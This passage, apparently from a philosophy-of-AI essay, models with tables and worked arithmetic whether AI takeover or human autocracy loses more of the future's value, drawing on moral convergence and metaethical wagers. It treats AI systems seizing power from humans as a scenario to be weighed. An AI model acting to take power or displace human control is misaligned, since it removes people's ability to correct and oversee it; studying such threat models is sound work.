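The loss ratio is then about 1.18, the retention ratio about 1.84 and the value gap about 0.13. (The v_A of 0.15 looks like some of the published guesses about unaligned AI, but those have a different baseline, so the resemblance means nothing.)

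Human-only convergence supplies about 76 per cent of the gap despite having the lowest credence, because it is the only scenario in which a human ruler does far better than an AI. It would still supply half the gap if its credence were only 7 per cent and the other two scenarios kept their relative proportions. No convergence has half the credence and supplies almost none of the gap. Someone who thinks human-only convergence unlikely therefore can't ignore it when estimating how much depends on who rules. (Whether to give such a scenario extra weight in decisions is a further question.)

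### Why averaging the ratios goes wrong

It is tempting to work out the retention ratio in each scenario and average the results. The three ratios are 1.2, 50 and 10, so the average is

0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 ≈ 15.4.

This would mean that an autocrat retains about 15 times as much value as an AI, even though his expected value is only 1.84 times as high.

The average is misleading because it ignores how much value each scenario involves. Without convergence, the human value is 0.001 and the AI value is 0.0001, so the ratio is 10, which adds 5 to the average. Broad convergence supplies nearly all the value that the AI is expected to retain, yet it adds only 0.36. If we cut the AI's value without convergence to 0.00001, the average jumps from 15 to 60, although the AI's expected value barely changes. Weighting each ratio by its scenario's share of v_A (98.7, 1.3 and 0.03 per cent)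 gives the correct figure of 1.84.

The simple average also depends on which ruler we put on the bottom of the fraction. If we average the AI's value divided by the autocrat's, we get 0.30, which would make the autocrat 3.3 times as good rather than 15.4. The two averages can even contradict each other. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, the autocrat retains 0.4 and the AI 0.1, and in the other the numbers are swapped. The two rulers have the same expected value, but averaging the ratios would make whichever ruler is on top of the fraction look 2.1 times as good as the other.

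The same problem can arise with the S × F model. MacAskill notes that the expected relative scale of the two problems may exceed a person's median estimate if she takes the extreme ratios seriously. Suppose the last three rows of his and Trammell's table are equally likely. Their proportional ratios average about 3,400. But the expected gain is 0.87 from raising F to its maximum and 0.0075 from making survival certain, so the ratio of expected gains is only about 115. That is below the median ratio of 361 and close to MacAskill and Trammell's overall judgement, which is on the order of 100.

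Averaging the loss ratios produces a smaller error here, giving 1.27 instead of the correct 1.18. Averaging the value gaps produces no error, because the average difference always equals the difference between the averages.

### Changing one input at a time

When we change the credence in one scenario, the other two have to change so that all three add up to 1. In the table, we keep the other two in the same proportion to each other.

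The autocrat's values of 0.6 under broad convergence and 0.5 under human-only convergence are roughly his chances of reflecting and acting on the result. If he becomes half as likely to reflect, both values halve.

Under human-only convergence, the AI's 0.01 can be the product of a 2 per cent chance that it starts in the human basin of attraction and a 50 per cent chance that it then reflects and acts on the result. The table raises the 2 per cent to 60 per cent, the figure from the first example in the one-dimensional model of basins.

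Trade matters most when there is no convergence. Suppose an autocrat has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the distant galaxies to other people, and an AI a 2 per cent chance, in line with the earlier illustration of rulers with nobody to bargain with. Perhaps 10 per cent of the value survives if those people want every galaxy for themselves, but nearly all of it could survive if they are satisfied with small shares.

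| Change | v_H | v_A | Loss ratio | Retention ratio | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.18 | 1.84 | 0.13 |
| Credence in broad convergence 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.17 | 3.59 | 0.14 |
| Credence in broad convergence 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| Credence in human-only convergence 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| Credence in human-only convergence 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 2.88 | 0.22 |
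| Credence in no convergence 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 1.37 | 1.84 | 0.20 |
| Credence in no convergence 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.85 | 0.05 |
| Autocrat half as likely to reflect | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Autocrat 50% more likely to reflect | 0.42 | 0.15 | 1.46 | 2.77 | 0.27 |
| AI has a 60% chance of starting in the human basin | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| Trade saves 10% of the value of galaxies left to others | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
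| Trade saves all of it | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 2.04 | 0.17 |

The autocrat's willingness to reflect has the largest effect, and it is the only input in the table that changes which ruler is better, but there is hardly any evidence about it. No ruler has ever had superintelligent advisers, so we can't observe what rulers do with them.

Credence in broad convergence has little effect on the gap. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 makes the expected outcome much better under both rulers but lowers the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12. Taking credence from human-only convergence, where the gap is large, narrows the overall gap, while taking it from no convergence, where the gap is tiny, widens it, and the two effects nearly cancel.

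The retention ratio also does not reflect the effect of no convergence. As the credence in no convergence rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio stays at about 1.84 while the gap between the two rulers falls by three quarters, because both lose value in almost the same proportion.

Aliens could also affect the retention ratio. MacAskill and Trammell point out that an AI that filled space with worthless structures might displace aliens who would have used the resources well, which could make the takeover worse than extinction. An autocrat who expanded as far would displace the same aliens. Suppose that under broad convergence the aliens would have achieved a tenth of the best future's value with those resources. Subtracting this loss lowers both v_H and v_A by 0.03, so the gap stays at 0.13 but the retention ratio rises from 1.84 to 2.05.

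### Where the ranking reverses

The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, before AI takeover became the better outcome.

| Input | Starting value | AI takeover is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in any scenario | 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 | never |
| Autocrat's chance of reflecting and acting on the result | 0.6 (broad) and 0.5 (human-only) | both fall by more than 46%, to below 0.32 and 0.27 |
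| v_H under broad convergence only | 0.6 | below 0.17 |
| v_H under human-only convergence only | 0.5 | below −0.14 |
| AI's chance of starting in the human basin | 0.02 | never |
| v_A under broad convergence only | 0.5 | above 0.93 |
| v_A with no convergence only | 0.0001 | above 0.26 |

The autocrat does better than the AI in every scenario, so changing the credences affects only how much better he does and cannot reverse the ranking. But this result follows from the illustrative values, and someone who agrees with Davidson that human takeover might be worse would reject some of them.

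If the autocrat is half as likely to reflect, for example, the AI is better under broad convergence (0.5 to 0.3), but the autocrat is still better under human-only convergence (0.25 to 0.01). The ranking now depends on the credences. With broad convergence held at 0.3, the autocrat is better overall if the credence in human-only convergence is above about 0.25, and the AI is better if it is lower. Two people who agree about what dictators are like could therefore still disagree about which outcome is worse, because they assign different credences to convergence.

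Even if the AI were certain to start in the human basin, it would remain slightly behind the autocrat, by 0.03. Trade alone would reverse the ranking only if about a quarter of the value survived under the AI when there was no convergence, while the autocrat left other people almost nothing. Cruelty could reverse it more easily, since the autocrat loses his lead if the suffering he is expected to cause cancels out 13 per cent of the best future's value.

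Smaller changes can together close the gap. If the autocrat is a quarter less likely to reflect, the gap is 0.06. If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of starting in the human basin, the gap is 0.07. With both changes, v_H and v_A are each about 0.21 and the gap disappears. Checking break-even values one at a time can therefore make the ranking seem more secure than it is.

### When a policy changes the two risks by different amounts

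The value gap is enough to judge a policy only if the policy trades one risk for the other one for one, and most real policies won't. For example, concentrating AI development in one company might lower takeover risk by one percentage point but raise autocracy risk by two.

To judge such a policy we also need c, the value retained under human control. Suppose c is 0.8 under both kinds of convergence and 0.1 without convergence, which makes it 0.45 overall. Preventing a point of AI takeover risk then gains (c − v_A), or about 0.30 per cent of the best future's value, and adding a point of autocracy risk loses (c − v_H), or about 0.17 per cent. The policy is worthwhile if it adds fewer than

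(c − v_A)/(c − v_H) ≈ 1.76

points of autocracy risk for each point of AI takeover risk it removes. Adding two points would be too many.

This limit is 1.5 under broad convergence, 2.6 under human-only convergence and 1.01 with no convergence. If the autocrat is half as likely to reflect, the overall limit falls to 0.96, so even a one-for-one exchange does slight harm.

### Inputs that move together

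MacAskill and Trammell give an example of how correlated inputs can mislead. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of an existential catastrophe is 2 per cent and F is 19 per cent. In the badly run world, the risk is 38 per cent and F is 1 per cent. On average, the risk is 20 per cent and F is 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world. The expected F of the future they have saved is only 1.9 per cent, so using the average F would overstate the value of preventing the catastrophe about fivefold.

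A correlation could also work the other way. If a given amount of computation can produce more intelligence than we expect, AI takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids it could create more value with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is probably weaker but call the question debatable.

An AI takeover might similarly be evidence against broad convergence, because an AI that had come to share our values through reflection would have less reason to seize power from us. Suppose the probability of an AI takeover is 10 per cent under broad convergence and 30 per cent in each of the other two scenarios. Learning of a takeover should then change our credences from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, which lowers v_A from 0.15 to 0.07.

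This lower figure should be compared with a v_H that also uses the new credences, because a policy that replaces an AI takeover with an autocracy makes a difference only in worlds where the takeover would have happened. With those credences, v_H falls from 0.28 to 0.20, and the gap is 0.14, almost the same as before. Leaving v_H at 0.28 would have given a gap of 0.22. Takeover may also be evidence of worse AI values within each scenario, as a commenter on Davidson's essay argued, and that would widen the gap.

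Other correlations make a reversal less likely. Perhaps reflection is unattractive to anyone with total power, whether human or AI. If both rulers become half as likely to reflect, the gap halves to 0.06, but the autocrat stays ahead.

### Blurred scenarios and guessed numbers

The boundaries between the three scenarios are also vague. Forethought requires only a "reasonably high fraction" of minds to agree under broad convergence, so 40 per cent and 90 per cent might both qualify. Human-only convergence could likewise mean that people agree only with those who share their religion. If a fifth of humanity shares yours, a randomly chosen autocrat would, by your standards, retain 0.1 in that scenario instead of 0.5. The overall gap would then fall from 0.13 to 0.05, even though the three credences stay the same.

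Partial agreement can instead widen the gap between the autocrat and the AI. In the earlier model of separate disagreements, where each one removed a tenth of the value, the autocrat retained 0.73 and the AI 0.12, although no two people fully converged. Someone using only three categories might class this case as no convergence, where it would add almost nothing to the gap. Moving a credence of 0.1 from no convergence to this case raises the gap from 0.13 to 0.19.

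The arithmetic gives a gap of 0.12845, but even the first decimal place is doubtful. The gap is −0.06 if human-only convergence has a credence of 0.05 and the autocrat is half as likely to reflect, and 0.39 if the credence is 0.4 and he is 50 per cent more likely to reflect. Running thousands of simulations with random inputs wouldn't solve this problem, because someone would still have to guess how likely each input was.

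The numbers may also be too high overall. They put an autocracy at 28 per cent of the best future's value, while MacAskill's estimate in Forethought's essay on convergence is 5–10 per cent for surviving futures in general. If we scale all the values down so that human control retains 10 per cent, v_H is 0.06 and v_A is 0.03. The value gap falls to 0.03 and the loss ratio to 1.03, while the retention ratio and the limit on exchanging one risk for the other stay the same.

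## Metaethical wagers and the scenario that should decide

So far we have weighted each convergence scenario only by how likely it is. Some people would also give more weight to scenarios in which more is at stake. The realist's wager, for example, starts from the possibility that nothing matters unless moral realism is true. If so, we could act as if realism were true, however unlikely it seems, because our choices couldn't make anything better or worse if it were false. Realism makes it more likely that humans and AIs would come to share values, so accepting the wager could change whether AI takeover or human autocracy looks worse.

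The wager has influenced at least one person's view of AI. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* reports that Yudkowsky held a version of it in 1997, while thinking about superintelligence. According to Carlsmith, it led Yudkowsky to want a technological singularity as soon as possible, a view he later considered badly misguided.

### Why nihilism might not count

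Suppose you are 99 per cent sure of nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what is good or what anyone should do. You can save a stranger without sacrificing anything. If nihilism is false, you should save him. If it is true, you have no reason either to save him or not to. So the 1 per cent chance that nihilism is false seems enough to decide in favour of saving him.

Ross defends this kind of reasoning in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006). He argues that we should never base our actions on a theory that makes no action better than any other, however probable the theory is. For theories that merely make our choices less important, we have to compare probabilities and stakes. If one theory has a 90 per cent chance of being true and makes one option better by 1 unit, while another has a 10 per cent chance and makes a different option better by 20, the second should guide us,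 because 0.1 × 20 is more than 0.9 × 1.

Ross's argument about nihilism seems to need a principle such as "choose an option if some theory favours it and none favours the alternative". MacAskill objected in 2013 that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. For example, suppose one theory ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A, and each treats all other pairs as incomparable. Under the principle, you would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever option you chose, you should have chosen a different one.

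MacAskill also argued that nihilism is infectious. A nihilist denies that options have any value, even zero, so nihilism can't be entered as a zero, as it could be if it meant that all options were equally good. If saving the stranger is worth 10 under realism, its expected value is 0.01 × 10 plus 0.99 times something undefined, which is undefined. Even a one-in-a-billion credence in nihilism would make that sum undefined, along with every average of v_H and v_A. MacAskill later proposed a solution, but anyone who leaves nihilism out of the calculation needs a reason.

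### The angel's deal

In *Against the normative realist's wager*, Carlsmith imagines an angel called Martha who knows the truth about metaethics. She will give you $100 if non-naturalist realism is true, meaning that there are mind-independent facts about what matters over and above the facts of nature. If it is false, she will burn you, your family and a hundred children alive. Someone who is 1 per cent sure of this kind of realism and 99 per cent sure of nihilism, and who thinks nothing matters under nihilism, should take the deal because it is worth a dollar in expectation.

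Carlsmith's first objection is that nobody should be certain that nothing matters in a purely natural world. Even a tiny doubt would make the deal terrible. If $100 does a fiftieth as much good as saving a life, the deal's expected gain is 0.0002 of a life. A credence of about two in a million that burning a hundred people matters in such a world would cancel that gain.

Carlsmith also objects that most of us would refuse the deal even if nihilism were the only alternative to realism. A nihilist thinks no fact requires her to care about her family or to stop caring. He compares her to a tribe that no longer believes a god lives in its temples but still loves the temples. Two neighbouring tribes, who still believe, agree to let a sorcerer burn the first tribe's temples in exchange for a few bricks for their own, reasoning that this protects the god in two places and harms him nowhere. The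 unbelievers reply that they never agreed to judge the deal by its effect on the god.

A reader of the essay answers that nothing supports the nihilist's choices. She wants to free a deer from barbed wire, but on her own view reading *Hamlet* instead would be just as reasonable. That seems right, but it doesn't show that we should ignore what she wants. Many people would probably go on wanting much the same things if they learned that nihilism is true. The philosophers Elliott and Isserow argue that learning this would usually make ordinary people worse off, but Williams (2023), in *Moral Nihilism*, gives reasons to doubt that they would be worse off at all.

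Reducing Suffering raises a different objection, that moral realism may be too confused an idea to bet on. It compares the bet to arguing that everyone should pray to an all-loving square circle because the rewards would be enormous if it existed. This objection works only for someone who is sure that realism makes no sense, and anyone less certain still has to decide how much weight to give realism.

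### How to compare the stakes

In *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, Sepielli (2018) names the difficulty of comparing values across moral theories as one of the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians care about the mean. If the only person alive goes from a welfare of 10 to 20, the total and the average both rise by 10. If there are two people at 10 and one of them rises to 20, the total rises by 10 again but the average rises by only 5. We could assume that the first change matters equally on both theories, or that the second does, and neither assumption is clearly better. On the first assumption, the second change matters half as much to the average utilitarian as to the total utilitarian. On the second, the first change matters twice as much to the average utilitarian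 as to the total utilitarian.

Realism and its rivals should be easier to compare, because someone can be a total utilitarian whether or not she believes in moral truths. The natural assumption is that saving a life matters equally either way. Carlsmith is tempted by this, but he also feels some pull towards giving objective value extra weight, which he calls "oomph". Some methods of comparing theories don't allow for oomph because they consider only how each theory ranks the options, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) criticises such methods. Tarsney (*Rationality and Moral Risk*, 2017) thinks comparisons should depend on what the theories claim, including their metaethics, so his approach might allow higher stakes under realism.

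Carlsmith suggests a practical way to find out how much weight someone really gives to realism. Martha now offers two buttons. The red one saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true, and the blue one saves N lives if it is false. Carlsmith asks what N would make you indifferent between them.

Suppose you give 10 per cent credence to this kind of realism, 1 per cent to things mattering in a purely natural world, and 89 per cent to nihilism. If you ignore nihilism, your N is 10. If you also think everything matters ten times as much under realism, your N is 100, and you would choose a 10 per cent chance of saving one life over a 90 per cent chance of saving 99. Few people would do this. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if it had only a 50 per cent chance of saving one life, so his N is below 0.5.

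### The case for acting on broad convergence

Forethought's essay on convergence makes a similar argument without relying on realism. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should act much more on the assumption that convergence is broad than that there is none, because we can achieve more if it is broad. They are replying to the view that, if nobody else will come to share your values, your best plan is to gain as much power as you can.

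In the earlier example, she has a billionth of the world's power (about eight times an equal share), and a future without convergence is on track to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she held all the power. If she spends her life increasing her power a hundredfold, that fraction rises to a millionth, a gain of about one part in a million.

Under broad convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that the chance of survival is 80 per cent and that a surviving future achieves 10 per cent of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 gains 0.00001 × 0.1, also one part in a million. Raising the 10 per cent by 0.000001 gains 0.8 × 0.000001, or 0.8 parts in a million. They think someone who devotes her life to either problem can gain more than this, and so achieve more than she could by seeking power.

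They give no evidence for this beyond their own judgement. It implies that a thousand such people could raise the chance of survival from 80 to at least 81 per cent, which seems optimistic but not absurd. However, their figure for power-seeking may be too high. At the start, the future's value is ten times her share of power, so nine tenths of that value may come from what other people do. If her power grows a hundredfold but other people's contribution stays the same, she gains only about one part in ten million.

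The comparison should also weigh each scenario by its probability. With illustrative credences of 0.3 for broad convergence and 0.5 for no convergence, her gain under broad convergence must exceed five thirds of her loss under no convergence. She would then have to raise the chance of survival by about 1.7 in 100,000.

The argument also assumes that a unit of value counts equally in both scenarios. One unit is the best future by her own standards if there is no convergence, and the best future by standards that many minds would share if convergence is broad. MacAskill doesn't value these units equally. His second reason for focusing on broad convergence is that he thinks he is much more likely to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale if convergence is broad. Forethought calls this reason "much more debatable", but it is independent of the first, so someone who would care equally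 in both scenarios can reject it and still accept the argument against seeking power.

MacAskill's second reason also complicates the comparison between rulers. A free and comfortable future might largely satisfy the common-sense values he expects to have without convergence, so he shouldn't assume it would be nearly worthless. Suppose that, without convergence, he would score human autocracy at 0.3 and AI takeover at 0.1. At a credence of 0.5, that scenario adds 0.1 to the overall value gap, compared with 0.00045 in the earlier calculation. Even if he cared only a tenth as much about that scenario, it would add 0.01, more than twenty times its original contribution.

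### Where the value is and where the choice matters

Someone choosing a career may want to know which scenario gives her the most value to protect, but comparing AI takeover with human autocracy requires knowing how much better one would be than the other. The table applies the earlier illustrative numbers to both questions, including the assumption that human control retains 0.8 under either kind of convergence and 0.1 without any.

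| Share of each quantity that comes from | Broad convergence | Human-only convergence | No convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value under human control | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| Expected value under human autocracy | 64% | 36% | under 1% |
| Expected value under AI takeover | 99% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gain from having human control instead of AI takeover | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Gain from having human autocracy instead of AI takeover | 23% | 76% | under 1% |

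Whoever is in charge, most of the value comes from the scenario of broad convergence, where human and AI values converge under reflection. But human-only convergence, where only human values do, accounts for most of the difference in value between a human autocrat and an AI, and for just over half the gain from preventing an AI takeover and keeping human control.

This affects which policies we should support, as in the earlier example of a policy that adds two percentage points of autocracy risk for every point of AI takeover risk it removes. On these numbers, the added autocracy risk is acceptable if convergence is human-only but too high if it is broad. Someone who considered only the scenario with the most value would therefore reject the policy, while someone who considered only the scenario where the choice of ruler matters most would support it.

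The two approaches disagree about which ruler is worse if the autocrat is half as likely to reflect, because the AI is then better under broad convergence but not under human-only convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument may be a good reason not to seek personal power, but it doesn't justify ranking the two risks as if broad convergence were certain. The ranking should depend on the average value gap across all three scenarios, adjusted for any extra weight we give to the stakes in one of them.

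### How the wager could reverse the ranking

Carlsmith argues that any credible form of non-naturalist realism should lead us to expect more convergence. We expect aliens and paperclip maximisers to agree with us about mathematics, so if morality is like mathematics, we should expect much more moral agreement among minds that reflect well enough. Betting on realism therefore also means giving more weight to broad convergence.

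The next table splits the credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 by whether realism is true, assuming a 50% chance that it is. The split is illustrative, and "realism" here is no longer limited to the non-naturalist kind.

| | If realism is true | If there is no moral truth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in broad convergence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Credence in human-only convergence | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
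| Credence in no convergence | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Value gap | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Value gap if the autocrat is half as likely to reflect | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

Someone who accepts the full wager uses only the first column. In the fourth row, she ignores about 71 per cent of what depends on the choice between rulers, but she still prefers the autocrat. In the last row, she prefers the AI by a clear margin.

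An anti-realist who cares just as much about the future has no reason to ignore the second column. Suppose she and the wagerer both give realism a 10 per cent chance. In the last row, the anti-realist's value gap is 0.1 × −0.09 + 0.9 × 0.06, or about 0.05, so she prefers the autocrat. The wagerer's gap is still −0.09. They therefore disagree about which outcome is worse, even though they agree about every probability and about how both rulers would behave.

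Someone can use Martha's buttons to help decide between these positions. In the last row, the AI is better if their N is above about 0.74, and the autocrat is better otherwise. An N below 0.5, like Carlsmith's, would favour the autocrat, though his figure is for non-naturalist realism only.

Accepting the wager shouldn't change anyone's predictions. A friend of Carlsmith's wondered whether to lower his credence in evolution because evolution causes trouble for realism. Carlsmith calls this a "bad move". Similarly, a developer who accepts the wager shouldn't change her estimate of how likely her AI is to ignore morality.

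Large enough stakes under realism could make N as high as anyone likes. Suppose the chance of realism is 1 per cent. With equal stakes, the autocrat in the last row is better by 0.06. If everything matters 73 times as much under realism, the two rulers are about equal. If it matters 1,000 times as much, realism has 91 per cent of the total weight and the AI is better by 0.07, although we have learned nothing new about either ruler.

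Once we allow a factor of 1,000, it is hard to justify stopping there. Carlsmith asks whether the commands of a god would matter even more than the realist's moral facts. He then imagines a spaghetti monster whose commands matter unimaginably more than the god's. If some view had infinite stakes, any nonzero credence in it would outweigh everything else.

The same problem arises without moral uncertainty. In the St Petersburg game, described in *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill 2024), someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n flips. The expected winnings are infinite, so a gambler who maximises expected money should pay any finite price to play, even though every possible prize is finite. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that the best solution for ordinary uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty too,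 but finds none of the existing solutions wholly satisfactory.

Until there is a better solution, we shouldn't use a made-up factor to decide which ruler is worse. Someone who wants to give realism extra weight could start with the largest N she would accept if real lives depended on the buttons.
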